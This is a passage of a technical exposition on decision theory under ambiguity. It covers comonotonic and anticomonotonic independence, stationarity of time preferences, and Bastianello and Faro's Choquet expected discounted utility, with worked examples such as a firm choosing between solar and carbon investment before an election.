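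Wakker's pessimism independence is stronger than Schmeidler's comonotonic independence. If f is preferred to g, mixing both with h must preserve that preference whenever g and h are comonotonic, whatever the relation between f and h. Under this condition, h cannot hedge g. It may hedge f, but that only strengthens the preference for f if the agent likes hedges. Wakker shows that replacing comonotonic independence with this axiom in Schmeidler's theorem makes the capacity convex, without a separate axiom of uncertainty aversion.

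An agent in Ellsberg's minority, who puts a weight of 0.6 on each colour, violates pessimism independence. Let f pay 10.1 on red and let g and h each pay 10 on black. She values f at 6.06 and g at 6. But she values an equal mixture of f and h at 5.03 and an equal mixture of g and h at 6, so her preference reverses. She satisfies optimism independence, which requires a preference for f over g to survive mixing with h only when f and h are comonotonic. That axiom reverses the inequality that defines a convex capacity.

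With cominimum independence, Asano and Kojima let the modeller choose which events can give rise to a hedge. Fix a list of events. Two acts are cominimum if each event on the list contains a state that is worst, within that event, for both acts. The axiom requires independence whenever f, g and h are pairwise cominimum. Comonotonic acts always pass this test, so the axiom is stronger than Schmeidler's, and the two coincide if the list contains every non-empty event. Under a technical condition on the list, the value of an act becomes

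V(f) = ∫ u(f) dμ + Σ εᵢ × (the lowest utility of f within Eᵢ), summed over the events Eᵢ on the list,

where μ is additive and the εᵢ are constants. All non-additivity sits in the second term.

The three-colour urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow, shows what this means. Put only "black or yellow" on the list. The capacity that Machina and Siniscalchi considered for this urn then has exactly the required form:

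V(f) = 1/3 f(red) + 1/6 f(black) + 1/6 f(yellow) + 1/3 min(f(black), f(yellow)),

with f in units of utility. Bets of 1 on black and on yellow are worth 1/6 each, but together they are worth 2/3, because each raises the minimum that the other leaves at zero. Bets on red and on black are worth 1/3 and 1/6, and together exactly 1/2. Those two bets are not comonotonic, so Schmeidler's axiom would have allowed a hedge between them. Cominimum independence excludes it, which seems right for this urn, where the only thing the agent does not know is how the 60 balls divide between black and yellow.

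### Independence for opposite acts only

Schmeidler required independence only for comonotonic acts, which cannot hedge one another. Principi and colleagues studied the effect of requiring it only for anticomonotonic acts, where hedging is greatest. Suppose x is the certainty equivalent of X, meaning the constant that is exactly as good as X. Under their axiom, if X and C are anticomonotonic, then αX + (1 − α)C must be exactly as good as αx + (1 − α)C.

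Schmeidler restricts the independence axiom to comonotonic acts, where leverage is at its maximum and hedging at its minimum. The opposite restriction, with leverage at its minimum and hedging at its maximum, forces expected utility with an ordinary probability when combined with weak order, monotonicity and continuity. The agent then cannot have any attitude to ambiguity. The expected result was another route to the Choquet model, because the two effects seem to cancel under Schmeidler's restriction and might have cancelled under the opposite one too.

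The proof centers on sums of payoffs. Suppose there are finitely many states and V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y) whenever X and Y are anticomonotonic.

1. A payoff of zero is anticomonotonic with itself, so V(0) = V(0) + V(0), and V(0) = 0. X and −X are anticomonotonic and add up to zero, so V(−X) = −V(X).
2. Let X and Y be comonotonic. X + Y is then comonotonic with Y and anticomonotonic with −Y. Adding X + Y and −Y gives X, so V(X) = V(X + Y) + V(−Y) = V(X + Y) − V(Y). V is therefore additive for comonotonic pairs as well.
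3. For any X and Y, number the states and split each payoff into a part that never falls along the list and a part that never rises. For example, (0, 2, 1) is (0, 2, 2) plus (0, 0, −1). The sum of the two rising parts is anticomonotonic with the sum of the two falling parts, so V separates them. By step 2, V also separates the two rising parts from each other, and likewise the two falling parts. Putting the parts of X back together, and those of Y, gives V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y).

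Step 1 rules out the agent with a weight of 0.4 on each colour, because she values winning 1 on red at 0.4 and losing 1 on red at −0.6, which do not sum to zero. It also explains why comonotonic additivity is much less demanding. Unless X is constant, X and −X are not comonotonic, so Schmeidler's restriction does not require the value of −X to be the negative of the value of X, and the other steps depend on that equality.

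The theorem implies that tests of independence should include anticomonotonic pairs, because an agent who satisfies the other axioms and violates independence anywhere must also violate it for some such pair. One test would be to find the sure payoff that a person thinks is as good as a bet of 10 on red, and then mix each equally with a bet of 10 on black. For the agent with weights of 0.4, the sure payoff is 4. The mixture of the two bets is worth 5 to her, but the mixture with the sure 4 pays 2 on red and 7 on black, which is worth only 4. If the experimenter had instead mixed in a second bet on red, both mixtures would have been worth 4, and her choices would have been consistent with expected utility. Even a long series of such comonotonic tests could therefore favour independence without showing whether it holds in general.

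The same restriction does weaken uncertainty aversion, which is an inequality. If a Choquet agent has to like mixtures only of anticomonotonic acts, her capacity need not be convex. It need only satisfy

v(A) ≤ v(A or B) − v(B) ≤ 1 − v(not A)

for events A and B that cannot both happen. Such an agent can appreciate every hedge between opposite acts and still dislike some mixtures of acts that are only partly opposed.

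### Is it a mistake to value a hedge?

The independence axiom is used both as a description of how people choose and as a standard of rational choice. The typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problems count against it as a description, but theorists disagree about whether they also count against it as a standard.

Schmeidler thought they were, and his own example involved two coins. People have tossed one many times and got about as many heads as tails, but nobody has tested the other. An agent may judge heads and tails equally likely for both coins, though for the untested coin only because she has no reason to favour either side. Karni and colleagues think it natural for her to prefer betting on the tested coin, and they deny that this has anything to do with limited rationality. They note that Savage himself wrote of feeling "relatively 'sure'" of some probabilities compared with others,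 although his theory does not let that feeling affect a choice. On this view, a hedge is valuable because it replaces a chance the agent knows little about with one she knows.

*Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* adds the argument that economists should at least question how heavily they rely on the standard axioms, because many thoughtful people hear the arguments for them and remain unconvinced. This is weaker evidence than the coins, since thoughtful people can persist in a mistake.

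Defenders of independence can return to the coin that decides whether you get h. If it lands heads, h is gone, and it seems odd to let a prize you did not get affect your choice between f and g. The best reply is that the agent has to choose before she knows how the coin lands. At that point the mixture of f and h offers an even chance of winning for every possible content of the urn, and the mixture of g and h does not. That is a real difference between the options in front of her. (The reply takes the mixture to be a lottery within each state, as if the toss came after the draw, and the other order needs an argument of its own.)

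A more serious objection comes from Bruno de Finetti, who argued in 1931 that bets acceptable one by one should never add up to a sure loss. He showed that an agent avoids this only if she values bets by an ordinary probability. Suppose our agent owns one bet that pays 1 if red and another that pays 1 if black. She values each alone at 0.4, so she should be willing to sell each for 0.41. If she sells both, she exchanges a certain 1 for a certain 0.82.

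But she would not sell the bet on red for 0.41, because she would be left with 0.41 and a bet worth 0.4, while the two bets together are worth 1. She loses money only if she prices each bet as though she did not own the other. Principi and colleagues observe that de Finetti and many later writers assumed, more or less implicitly, that the values of bets add up, an assumption they themselves find natural in finance but highly restrictive for an individual's choices. The assumption also begs the question here, because the values do not add up for someone who values hedges.

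The anticomonotonic theorem helps de Finetti's defenders somewhat, because additivity for all bets follows once they justify it for bets that move in opposite directions. But those are the hardest cases to justify. If someone owns a bet on red from an urn of unknown composition, they would have to persuade her that a bet on black is worth no more to her than if she owned nothing, even though holding both bets would guarantee her a payment.

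## Stationarity when the payments are uncertain

A coin toss between acts leaves the agent with only one of them, but she receives all the payments made at different dates, so combining those payments requires no coin toss. For such payments, stationarity plays the role that independence plays in a one-period choice. Stationarity was originally a condition on payments without uncertainty.

### Sure payments

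Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions on how an agent ranks infinite streams already imply impatience. He revised the conditions in 1972. Write (x, d) for the stream that pays x at date 0 and then everything in d one date later. Stationarity requires that, for every sure payment x and all sure streams d and d′,

d is at least as good as d′ if and only if (x, d) is at least as good as (x, d′).

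Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, an early version of their article, give the example of a PhD candidate with two job offers. One university would pay her 10 in September, 20 in October and 1 in November. The other would pay 5, 23 and 2, and she is indifferent between them. A new law then moves the start of the academic year to October and obliges every university to pay new staff 7 in September. All the salaries now arrive a month later, and the 7 is the same at both universities, so by stationarity she should still be indifferent. (The axiom compares two choices made in advance. It does not require her to feel the same way once October comes.)

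Koopmans' other important condition is time separability, which requires that the agent's ranking of payments at the first two dates not depend on the later payments that both streams share. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a clean proof that the two conditions, with some milder ones, imply a constant discount factor.

Time separability applies only to dates 0 and 1. Under stationarity, putting a common payment in front of two streams does not change their ranking, so the same property must hold for dates 1 and 2, then for dates 2 and 3, and so on. Stationarity also means that the ranking of payments after date 0 does not depend on a common payment at date 0. Together with continuity, these properties imply that the value of a stream is a sum, V₀(d₀) + V₁(d₁) + V₂(d₂) + …, with one function for each date.

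Delaying every stream by one date and putting the same payment first does not change their ranking, so V₁(d₀) + V₂(d₁) + … must rank the streams as the original sum does. Two such sums always give the same ranking only if one is a multiple of the other, apart from constants. V₁ is therefore β times V₀ for some number β, V₂ is β times V₁ for the same β, and so on. If we write u for V₀, the payment at date t contributes β^t u(d_t) to the sum.

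The milder conditions keep β below 1. For β above 1, Bleichrodt and colleagues construct an agent who violates monotonicity by preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime.

Stationarity would not fix the discount factor by itself. Without time separability, as Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, explains, the value of a stream need only be some function of its first payment and the value of the rest:

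U(d₀, d₁, d₂, …) = φ(d₀, U(d₁, d₂, …)).

How heavily the agent discounts the future can then depend on how much she consumes today.

People violate stationarity even when the payments are certain. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Economists developed hyperbolic discounting and similar models in response to such choices. These violations have nothing to do with hedging, and Bastianello and Faro leave them aside by keeping β constant.

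### Inserting an uncertain payment

With sure payments, it makes no difference whether the common payment comes at date 0 or later. If two streams agree before date t, the agent can drop the payments they share, insert a new one in front of what remains, and put the dropped payments back. By stationarity, no step changes the ranking.

Bastianello and Faro take this later insertion as their model for the uncertain case. Let d be a list of sure payments for the dates before t, and let e and e′ be sure streams for the dates after t. Let f, g and h be uncertain payments that depend only on events resolved by date t. Strong stationarity requires that

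(d, f, e) is at least as good as (d, g, e′) if and only if (d, h, f, e) is at least as good as (d, h, g, e′).

Everything from date t onwards moves back by one date, and h fills the gap.

Only the payments move. If f depends on an election held at date t, the agent waits one more period for the money but not for the result. This matters for hedging because, if the election also moved to date t + 1, h would be paid before the result was known, so it could not depend on the result or offset f.

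The same restriction, called measurability, explains why the axiom has to cover every date t. Nothing has resolved at date 0, so an axiom about insertions at date 0 would apply only to sure payments. Dropping shared payments and putting them back would not extend that axiom to later dates, because dropping them would move f to a date before its events had resolved.

Stationarity is a much weaker axiom when the inserted payment must be sure. Epstein (1983) proposed this version for streams with known probabilities, and Kochov interprets it to mean that an agent's attitude to uncertainty does not depend on the date of consumption. If she prefers a sure 5 to a bet, she still prefers it when both are delayed by a year. Strong stationarity requires this and also requires her to ignore how the inserted payment combines with the delayed one.

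Bastianello and Faro's first theorem gives the consequence. They assume weak order and nondegeneracy, as in Schmeidler's theorem, and they allow only acts with bounded payments and finitely many relevant events. Her preferences satisfy continuity, monotonicity, time separability and strong stationarity exactly when there are a probability P, a continuous utility u and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 such that she ranks acts by

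V(h) = E_P[Σ β^t u(h_t)].

Time separability here applies only to sure streams. Monotonicity is the condition from Schmeidler's theorem, with streams in place of lotteries. P and β are unique, and u is unique up to the choice of its zero and unit. With an ordinary probability, the expectation of the sum equals the sum of the expectations, so this becomes the discounted expected utility of the first section.

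The axiom need only cover acts with at most two uncertain payments, because an agent who follows the formula also keeps her ranking when every payment in both streams is uncertain.

### Solar, carbon and an election

Bastianello and Faro use an example to argue that strong stationarity is too demanding. In 2021 a firm must choose between investing in solar technology and building a carbon plant. If the Democrats win the 2022 election (event A), they will subsidise green firms, and solar will bring in 10 that year while carbon brings in nothing. If they lose, the Republicans will subsidise traditional energy, and carbon will bring in 10 while solar brings in nothing. The manager puts the same weight on both results and is indifferent between the investments.

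The Republicans, who are in office, then postpone all subsidies to 2023 for budget reasons. They also promise that, if they win, the firm will get a tax cut worth 7 in 2022 whichever investment it has made. By strong stationarity, the manager should still be indifferent.

But carbon now looks riskier. If the Democrats win, a firm with a carbon plant gets nothing for two years in a row. A firm with solar gets something whoever wins, either the tax cut in 2022 or the subsidy in 2023.

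To put numbers on this, let utility be linear, let β be 0.9, and measure all values from 2022, when the tax cut would arrive. The discounted totals after the change are:

| Investment | Democrats win | Democrats lose |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 7 |
| Carbon | 0 | 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 |

Suppose the manager takes the Choquet expectation of these totals, with v(A) = v(not A) = 0.4. Before the change, each investment was worth 10 × 0.4 = 4. Solar is now a sure 7 plus another 2 if the Democrats win, so it is worth 7 + 2 × 0.4 = 7.8. Carbon is worth 16 × 0.4 = 6.4, so she is no longer indifferent between them.

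The tax cut alone is worth 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 to her, and either delayed subsidy alone is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, for a total of 6.4. Carbon is worth exactly 6.4 because the tax cut and the carbon subsidy are comonotonic. Solar is worth 7.8, which is 1.4 more than the sum of its parts.

Other weights give other choices:

| Weight on each result | Either investment before | Solar after | Carbon after |
|---|---|---|---|
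| 0.4 | 4 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

A manager with ordinary probabilities of one half remains indifferent. A manager with weights of 0.6 is an optimist and prefers leverage, because she would rather have a chance of getting 16 than be sure of getting at least 7.

The gap has a simple formula. Let u(0) = 0 and suppose, as in the example, that βu(10) is greater than u(7). Then

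solar is worth u(7) + [βu(10) − u(7)] × v(A),

carbon is worth [u(7) + βu(10)] × v(not A).

The manager was indifferent at the start, so v(A) = v(not A), and the two terms with βu(10) cancel when we subtract. What remains is

u(7) × (1 − v(A) − v(not A)).

With weights of 0.4 this is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, and with weights of 0.6 it is −1.4. If βu(10) were smaller than u(7), it would replace u(7) in the calculation. Either way, the gap is the amount solar guarantees regardless of who wins, multiplied by the weight the manager has not allocated to either result. The discount factor affects the size of the guarantee but cannot create or remove the gap.

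Strong stationarity requires the gap to be zero, so v(A) and v(not A) must add up to 1. This rules out the cautious manager's preference for solar, the optimist's preference for carbon, and being cautious about some events but optimistic about others. Bastianello and Faro point out that people do combine the two. In a 1991 experiment, Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found that people sought uncertainty when betting on subjects they felt competent in, but not otherwise.

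A defender of the axiom can reply that the tax cut is the same for both investments and should drop out of the comparison. That argument is good for a sure payment of 7, but weaker for a payment that depends on the same election as the subsidies. The coin argument for independence does not apply here, because the firm can receive both the tax cut and the subsidy, and its choice of investment determines whether it receives them together.

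### Why every pair of events must add up

The election involves only an event and its complement, but the same method works for any two events A and B that cannot both happen. Let v(A) be the sure payment, in units of utility, that is as good as a bet of 1 on A at the same date. We then delay both the bet and the sure payment by one date, and insert a payment of 0.9 if B occurs.

With β = 0.9, the delayed bet is now worth 0.9 if A occurs. Together with the inserted payment it gives 0.9 on "A or B", which is worth 0.9 × v(A or B). The other stream gives 0.9 × v(A) for certain and 0.9 if B occurs, which is worth 0.9 × v(A) + 0.9 × v(B). Strong stationarity makes the two streams equally good, so

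v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B),

and v is an ordinary probability.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2024), in *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time*, measure probabilities directly by waiting times. For example, someone might be indifferent between receiving 10 a year for ever if an event E occurs, and nothing otherwise, and receiving a sure 10 a year for 13.9 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the first 13.9 years of a permanent income account for half its present value, so this person gives E a probability of one half.

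Suppose the agent is indifferent between betting on E and betting on not E. If both bets start 13.9 years later, and both streams pay an income of 10 until then if E occurs, stationarity keeps her indifferent. The first stream is now a permanent bet on E. The second pays for the first 13.9 years if E occurs and from then on if it does not. An income in either period is worth half as much as a permanent one, so in every state the second stream is as good as a sure income for the first 13.9 years. By monotonicity, the second stream as a whole is as good as that sure income, and so is the bet on E, since she is indifferent between the two streams. E must therefore have probability one half. With Ellsberg's urns, it follows that betting on the unknown urn must be as good as betting on the known one.

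An agent who gives E and not E a weight of 0.4 each would disagree with the step that uses stationarity. She values the bet on E forever as much as a sure income lasting about 10.2 years, and the stream that switches from E to not E as much as one lasting 13.9 years.

The firm's manager could keep strong stationarity if she gave up monotonicity instead. Suppose she took the Choquet expectation of each year's payment separately and then added up the discounted results. The tax cut would add 2.8 to both investments, each would be worth 6.4, and she would remain indifferent. But suppose she were then offered 10 in 2022 if the Democrats win and 11.11 in 2023 if they lose. Since 0.9 × 11.11 is 10, she would get the equivalent of 10 in 2022 whoever wins, yet she would value the offer at only 4 + 4 = 8 and prefer a sure 9. That seems a worse mistake than valuing a hedge. Bastianello and Faro keep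 monotonicity and restrict stationarity to comonotonic payments.

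## Comonotonic stationarity and Choquet expected discounted utility

Bastianello and Faro call the restricted axiom comonotonic stationarity. In the notation of strong stationarity, it requires that if h, the inserted payment, is comonotonic with both f and g, then

(d, f, e) is at least as good as (d, g, e′) if and only if (d, h, f, e) is at least as good as (d, h, g, e′).

Only the condition on h is new. As with comonotonic independence, f and g need not be comonotonic with each other.

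### Which insertions the axiom covers

Suppose utility is linear, β is 0.9, and A and not A each have a weight of 0.4. Let f pay 10 if A occurs and nothing otherwise, and let g pay 4 for sure, so that each is worth 4. The table gives the totals discounted to date t, and their Choquet expectations, when another payoff arrives at date t and f or g arrives one date later.

| Inserted payment | Followed by f | Followed by g |
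|---|---|---|
| 5 if A | 14 if A, 0 if not: worth 5.6 | 8.6 if A, 3.6 if not: worth 5.6 |
| 5 if not A | 9 if A, 5 if not: worth 6.6 | 3.6 if A, 8.6 if not: worth 5.6 |

The inserted payment h, which is 5 if A occurs, is comonotonic with both f and g, so the axiom applies and the agent stays indifferent. Delay multiplies f by β, which does not change the order of its payoffs across states. So h + βf has the same decision weights as h and f, and V(h + βf) = V(h) + βV(f). The same holds for g. Inserting h adds V(h) to the value of both streams and multiplies V(f) and V(g) by β, so it cannot reverse the ranking of the two streams.

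The payment of 5 if not A is not comonotonic with f. When it comes before f, not A is still the worse event overall and has a weight of 0.6, so the 5 contributes 3, compared with 2 when it comes before the sure payment. The axiom does not cover this case, so an agent who satisfies it may prefer either stream. In the election example, the tax cut is comonotonic with the carbon subsidy but not with the solar subsidy, so the axiom does not restrict the manager's choice.

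When a payment of 5 if A occurs comes first, f leaves the agent with 14 or nothing, while g leaves her with 8.6 or 3.6. A cautious person might switch to g, but even the restricted axiom rules this out. Bastianello and Faro hold that comonotonic payments raise no concerns about correlation. This is right for someone whose caution comes entirely from not knowing the probabilities, because she already put a heavy weight on f's bad event when she judged f to be worth 4.

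Comonotonic stationarity is wrong for someone who dislikes variable totals even when she knows the odds. Suppose A has a known probability of one half, and she values a stream by the expected square root of its total, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. A payment of 10 if A occurs is then as good to her as a sure 2.5. Now suppose that another payment of 10 if A occurs is added one period before each. The totals are 19 or 0 with the bet, and 12.25 or 2.25 with the sure payment. The expected square roots are about 2.18 and 2.5, so she now prefers the sure payment, which violates the condition.

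### Dates in place of lotteries

In Schmeidler's theory the agent hedges by mixing acts through a lottery. Here she does it by what Bastianello and Faro call "time mixing". The parallel is close, because

h + βf = (1 + β) × [h/(1 + β) + βf/(1 + β)].

Apart from the factor 1 + β, inserting h before f gives a weighted average of the two, with weights of about 0.53 and 0.47 when β is 0.9. Strong stationarity thus corresponds to the independence axiom, and comonotonic stationarity to comonotonic independence. Stationarity for sure insertions corresponds to certainty independence, a parallel that Bastianello and Faro credit to Kochov.

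Dates have an advantage over lotteries because they don't require known probabilities. Bastianello and Vergopoulos note that many authors have criticised Anscombe and Aumann's setting for assuming them. Models can keep a second source of uncertainty without known probabilities, but unlike models that use dates, they then need axioms with notions of independence between the two sources that Bastianello and Vergopoulos find somewhat unnatural.

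In exchange, outcomes must vary without gaps, as amounts of money do. Otherwise, there may be no sure stream as good as a given act. Bastianello and Vergopoulos avoid this requirement by making time continuous, so that the agent can adjust how long a payment lasts instead of its size.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Bastianello and Faro keeps the setting and the other axioms of their theorem on discounted expected utility. An agent's preferences satisfy continuity, monotonicity, time separability and comonotonic stationarity exactly when there are a capacity v, a continuous utility u and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 such that she ranks acts by

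V(h) = ∫ Σ β^t u(h_t) dv.

Under Choquet expected discounted utility, the agent adds up the stream's discounted utilities in each state, then takes the Choquet expectation of these totals across states. The capacity and the discount factor are unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The proof that the axioms imply the formula starts with sure streams. Sure payments are always comonotonic, so for these streams comonotonic stationarity is the same as Koopmans' stationarity. His theorem gives the value U(d) = Σ β^t u(d_t).

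Next, every act h has an equally good sure stream. An act in this setting depends on finitely many events, so it can give only finitely many streams. By monotonicity, h is no better than the best of them and no worse than the worst. By continuity, some sure stream between these two is then as good as h, and V(h) is the value U of that stream.

Monotonicity also reduces the problem to a single period. Let H(s) be the discounted total of the utilities that h gives in state s. If two acts have the same total in every state, the agent is indifferent between the streams they give in each state, and so between the acts. V(h) therefore depends only on H, so V(h) = I(H) for some rule I that assigns values to payoffs.

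To see how I treats constants, take an act with one uncertain payment and a sure payment at the same date that is equally good. Insert another sure payment just before each. The two stay equally good, because a sure payment is comonotonic with everything. If the inserted payment adds c to each total, then

I(c + βH) = c + βI(H).

With c = 0, this becomes I(βH) = βI(H). We can therefore also value a payoff too large for any available act by multiplying it by β enough times to bring it within range, applying I, and dividing by β the same number of times. Combining the two equations gives I(c + X) = c + I(X) for every payoff X that takes finitely many values.

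The next step is the only one that inserts an uncertain payment. Let X and Y be comonotonic payoffs, and let k be the constant I(X), so that X and k have the same value. Take one act that pays X/β and another that pays k/β, both at a date late enough for all the relevant events to have resolved. (If necessary, shrink everything by a power of β first.) Then delay both by one date and insert Y. The delay turns X/β back into X and k/β into k. Y is comonotonic with X and with the constant, so the axiom keeps the acts equally good:

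I(X + Y) = I(k + Y) = k + I(Y) = I(X) + I(Y).

The functional I satisfies comonotonic additivity, and by monotonicity it never falls when a payoff rises. By Schmeidler's 1986 theorem, I is therefore a Choquet expectation, where v(A) is the value of a payoff of 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

Under strong stationarity, Y could be any payoff. The same argument would make I additive for every pair of payoffs and v an ordinary probability, so one proof covers both of Bastianello and Faro's theorems.

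In Bastianello and Vergopoulos's continuous-time setting, the difference arises at one step of their argument that the probabilities of two disjoint events E and F add up. The argument uses stationarity three times. In two of these uses, the inserted income is the same in every state, so an agent who accepts only comonotonic stationarity can accept the step. In the other use, an income that depends on E comes before a bet on F. These are not comonotonic, so she can reject the step, and her weights need not add up.

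### Streams that are uncertain at many dates

The axiom compares streams with at most two uncertain payments, but the formula has consequences for streams that are uncertain at every date. Suppose two streams have the same sure payments before date t and are uncertain from then on. Bastianello and Faro prove that inserting a payment h at date t preserves their ranking if h is comonotonic with every later payment in both streams.

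Between any two states in which h differs, each later payment either moves in the same direction as h or stays the same, so the discounted sum of these payments does too. This makes h comonotonic with the sum, and the result then follows from comonotonic additivity. This stronger condition was the axiom in an early version of the article. The published theorem assumes a weaker axiom, from which the stronger condition follows.

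The later payments need not be comonotonic with each other. In the earlier example with three states and squared weights, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) hedged each other, and both were comonotonic with (0, 1, 1). With β = 0.9, the first followed by the second is worth 11.3/9, while the first followed by itself is worth 9.5/9. Inserting (0, 1, 1) at the start of each stream multiplies the stream's value by 0.9 and then adds 4/9, so the agent still prefers the stream with the hedge.

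But the payments before date t do have to be sure. If the agent had an earlier bet that hedged f, delaying f by another date would shrink f and could change the value of that hedge, whatever payment came in between. For an agent with ordinary probabilities, the earlier payments can be uncertain as long as both streams share them.

The condition on h is stricter than the formula needs, since it would be enough for h to be comonotonic with the discounted total of what follows. But an observer could not check that weaker condition without already knowing the agent's utility and discount factor, whereas comparing h with each payment separately requires only a ranking of outcomes.

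### Adding up first or taking expectations first

With an ordinary probability, it makes no difference whether the agent sums over dates or takes expectations first. With a capacity, the two expressions

∫ Σ β^t u(h_t) dv and Σ β^t ∫ u(h_t) dv

can give different values. Take the two streams from the first section, which follow a bet of 10 on A with either the same bet or the opposite one. Their discounted totals were 17.1 or 0 for the same bet twice, and 9 or 8.1 for opposite bets.

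| Weight on each event | Same bet twice, summing first | Opposite bets, summing first | Either stream, expectations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.84 | 8.46 | 6.84 |
| 0.5 | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| 0.6 | 10.26 | 8.64 | 10.26 |

Taking the Choquet expectation at each date before discounting leaves out hedging between dates. An agent modelled this way can be very averse to uncertainty at each date and still not care whether next year's bet offsets this year's. If the capacity is convex, this method can give a stream a lower value than discounting first would, but never a higher one, and the difference is the value of the hedges. The two methods agree when the payments at all dates are comonotonic.

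The second method is easier to use because it needs only the weights of events that matter at a single date. Summing first requires weights for events such as "the discounted total is at least 8.5", which can depend on the whole history.

There is no way to keep the attractions of both, as Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show. They arrange payments in a table with a row for each state and a column for each date. Stream monotonicity requires that replacing a row by a better stream improve the whole table, and act monotonicity requires the same for replacing a column by a better act. They prove that an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences, who always prefers more money in any cell, can satisfy both only by following discounted expected utility. (Their discount factors can be any positive numbers,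 so the result does not depend on constant discounting.)

Choquet expected discounted utility violates act monotonicity. Suppose the agent with weights of 0.4 holds a bet of 10 on A at date 1. For date 2, a bet of 10.5 on A is worth 4.2 by itself, and a bet of 10 on not A is worth 4. But the whole stream is worth about 7.0 with the bet on A and 8.46 with the bet on not A. Taking expectations before discounting would instead violate stream monotonicity, as when the manager preferred a sure 9 to the equivalent of a sure 10.

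Li and colleagues observe that most papers pick one order without discussing it. For payments over time, giving up act monotonicity seems the better choice. Only one state will occur, and the agent will receive everything in that row, so each row is an outcome she could end up with, whereas comparing columns one at a time ignores what else she holds.

Li and colleagues argue that Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity axiom, which also compares acts state by state, takes the less plausible of the two routes. But there each state gives a lottery, and the agent receives only one of its prizes. She receives all of a stream, so their criticism doesn't automatically apply to streams.

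### Caution about some events and confidence about others

The theorem allows any capacity, so comonotonic stationarity does not imply a particular attitude to uncertainty. Bastianello and Faro see this as an advantage over theories that assume uncertainty aversion. It is also compatible with Heath and Tversky's findings on the competence hypothesis.

Consider someone who follows football closely and knows nothing about a foreign election between two parties. A state gives the result of a match, which her team either wins or does not, and the winner of the election, so there are four states. She might have these weights:

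| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| any single state | 0.3 |
| her team wins; her team does not win | 0.6 each |
| the first party wins; the second party wins | 0.4 each |
| either of the other two pairs of states | 0.5 |
| any three states | 0.8 |

This is a capacity, since the weight never falls as an event grows. It is neither convex, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1, nor concave, because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1. The rows for 0.6 and 0.4 in the table of streams now describe the same person. She prefers to make the same bet at both dates on the match, where it is worth 10.26 to her against 8.64 for opposite bets, but she prefers opposite bets on the election, where they are worth 8.46 against 6.84 for the same bet twice.

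Bastianello and Faro suggest the neo-additive capacities of Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant as examples of capacities that are neither convex nor concave. These have the form v(A) = (1 − δ)P(A) + δα for every event A that is neither impossible nor certain, where P is a probability and δ and α lie between 0 and 1. They mix attitudes, but they cannot represent different attitudes to football and elections, because v(A) + v(not A) = 1 − δ + 2δα for every such event. The agent therefore gains from combining opposite bets on every subject or on none. Modelling competence requires weights that depend on the subject, as in the table.

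Because of this freedom, someone's choices about one event reveal nothing about whether she will want to hedge on another. The axiom predicts only that comonotonic insertions will leave her ranking unchanged.

### Stationarity for opposite payments only

Suppose we reverse the restriction and require stationarity only when the inserted payment is anticomonotonic with both f and g. The result that follows is an inference from two articles, neither of which states it. Bastianello and Faro do not consider anticomonotonic insertions. Principi and colleagues, who showed that independence for anticomonotonic acts already implies expected utility, mention Bastianello and Faro only in a footnote listing uses of comonotonicity.

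Most of the proof above carries over unchanged. A sure payment is anticomonotonic with every payment, so the axiom still gives discounted utility for sure streams, and I still satisfies I(c + βH) = c + βI(H). The step with X and Y works for anticomonotonic payoffs too, because Y is anticomonotonic with the constant k as well as with X. Hence

I(X + Y) = I(X) + I(Y) whenever X and Y are anticomonotonic.

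The theorem of Principi and colleagues then implies that I is additive for all pairs. Their result for finitely many states is enough, because any two payoffs here depend on finitely many events. The capacity is therefore a probability, and the agent follows discounted expected utility.

Bets on disjoint events show most directly why the weights must be additive. If A and B cannot both happen, no change of state raises the payoff of both bets, so they are anticomonotonic. The earlier argument that v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) inserted a bet on B before a bet on A in one stream and before a sure payment in the other. In both streams, the inserted bet is anticomonotonic with the payoff that follows it, so the argument does not need full strong stationarity.

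To test whether someone follows discounted expected utility, an experimenter should therefore insert payments that offset the ones they precede. With the agent from the first table, inserting 5 if A would reveal nothing, while inserting 5 if not A would reveal a difference of 1.

### Limits of the model

The discount factor is constant, so someone whose choice between two sure payments reverses when both are delayed violates comonotonic stationarity even when there is no uncertainty. A failed test could therefore result from how a person discounts, and an experimenter would have to repeat the test with sure payments to find out.

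Each act can also depend on only finitely many events, which excludes even a simple stream such as a bet on a new coin toss every year forever.

A more substantive difficulty is that only the discounted total in each state matters. With β = 0.9, 10 units of utility next year if A occurs are perfectly hedged by about 236 units thirty years later if A does not occur. Someone who would go hungry next year if A does not occur might well deny that the second offsets the first. But if she ranks sure streams by discounted utility, the two outcomes are equally good, so monotonicity commits her to treating them as a perfect hedge.

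Finally, the agent makes all her choices at date 0. The formula gives her plan but does not determine whether she will still want the second half of a hedge after learning how the first half turned out. That depends on how she revises her capacity, and there is more than one rule for this.

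## Uncertainty aversion across dates

Comonotonic stationarity allows any capacity, so both the cautious manager who prefers solar and the optimist who prefers carbon satisfy it. Describing someone who always likes a hedge requires a further axiom. Bastianello and Faro discuss two. One extends stationarity to more insertions, and the other compares repeating a bet with switching to a different one.

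### Insertions that can only help one side

Pessimistic stationarity includes comonotonic stationarity and adds a condition for an inserted payment h that is comonotonic with g but perhaps not with f:

if (d, f, e) is at least as good as (d, g, e′), then (d, h, f, e) is at least as good as (d, h, g, e′).

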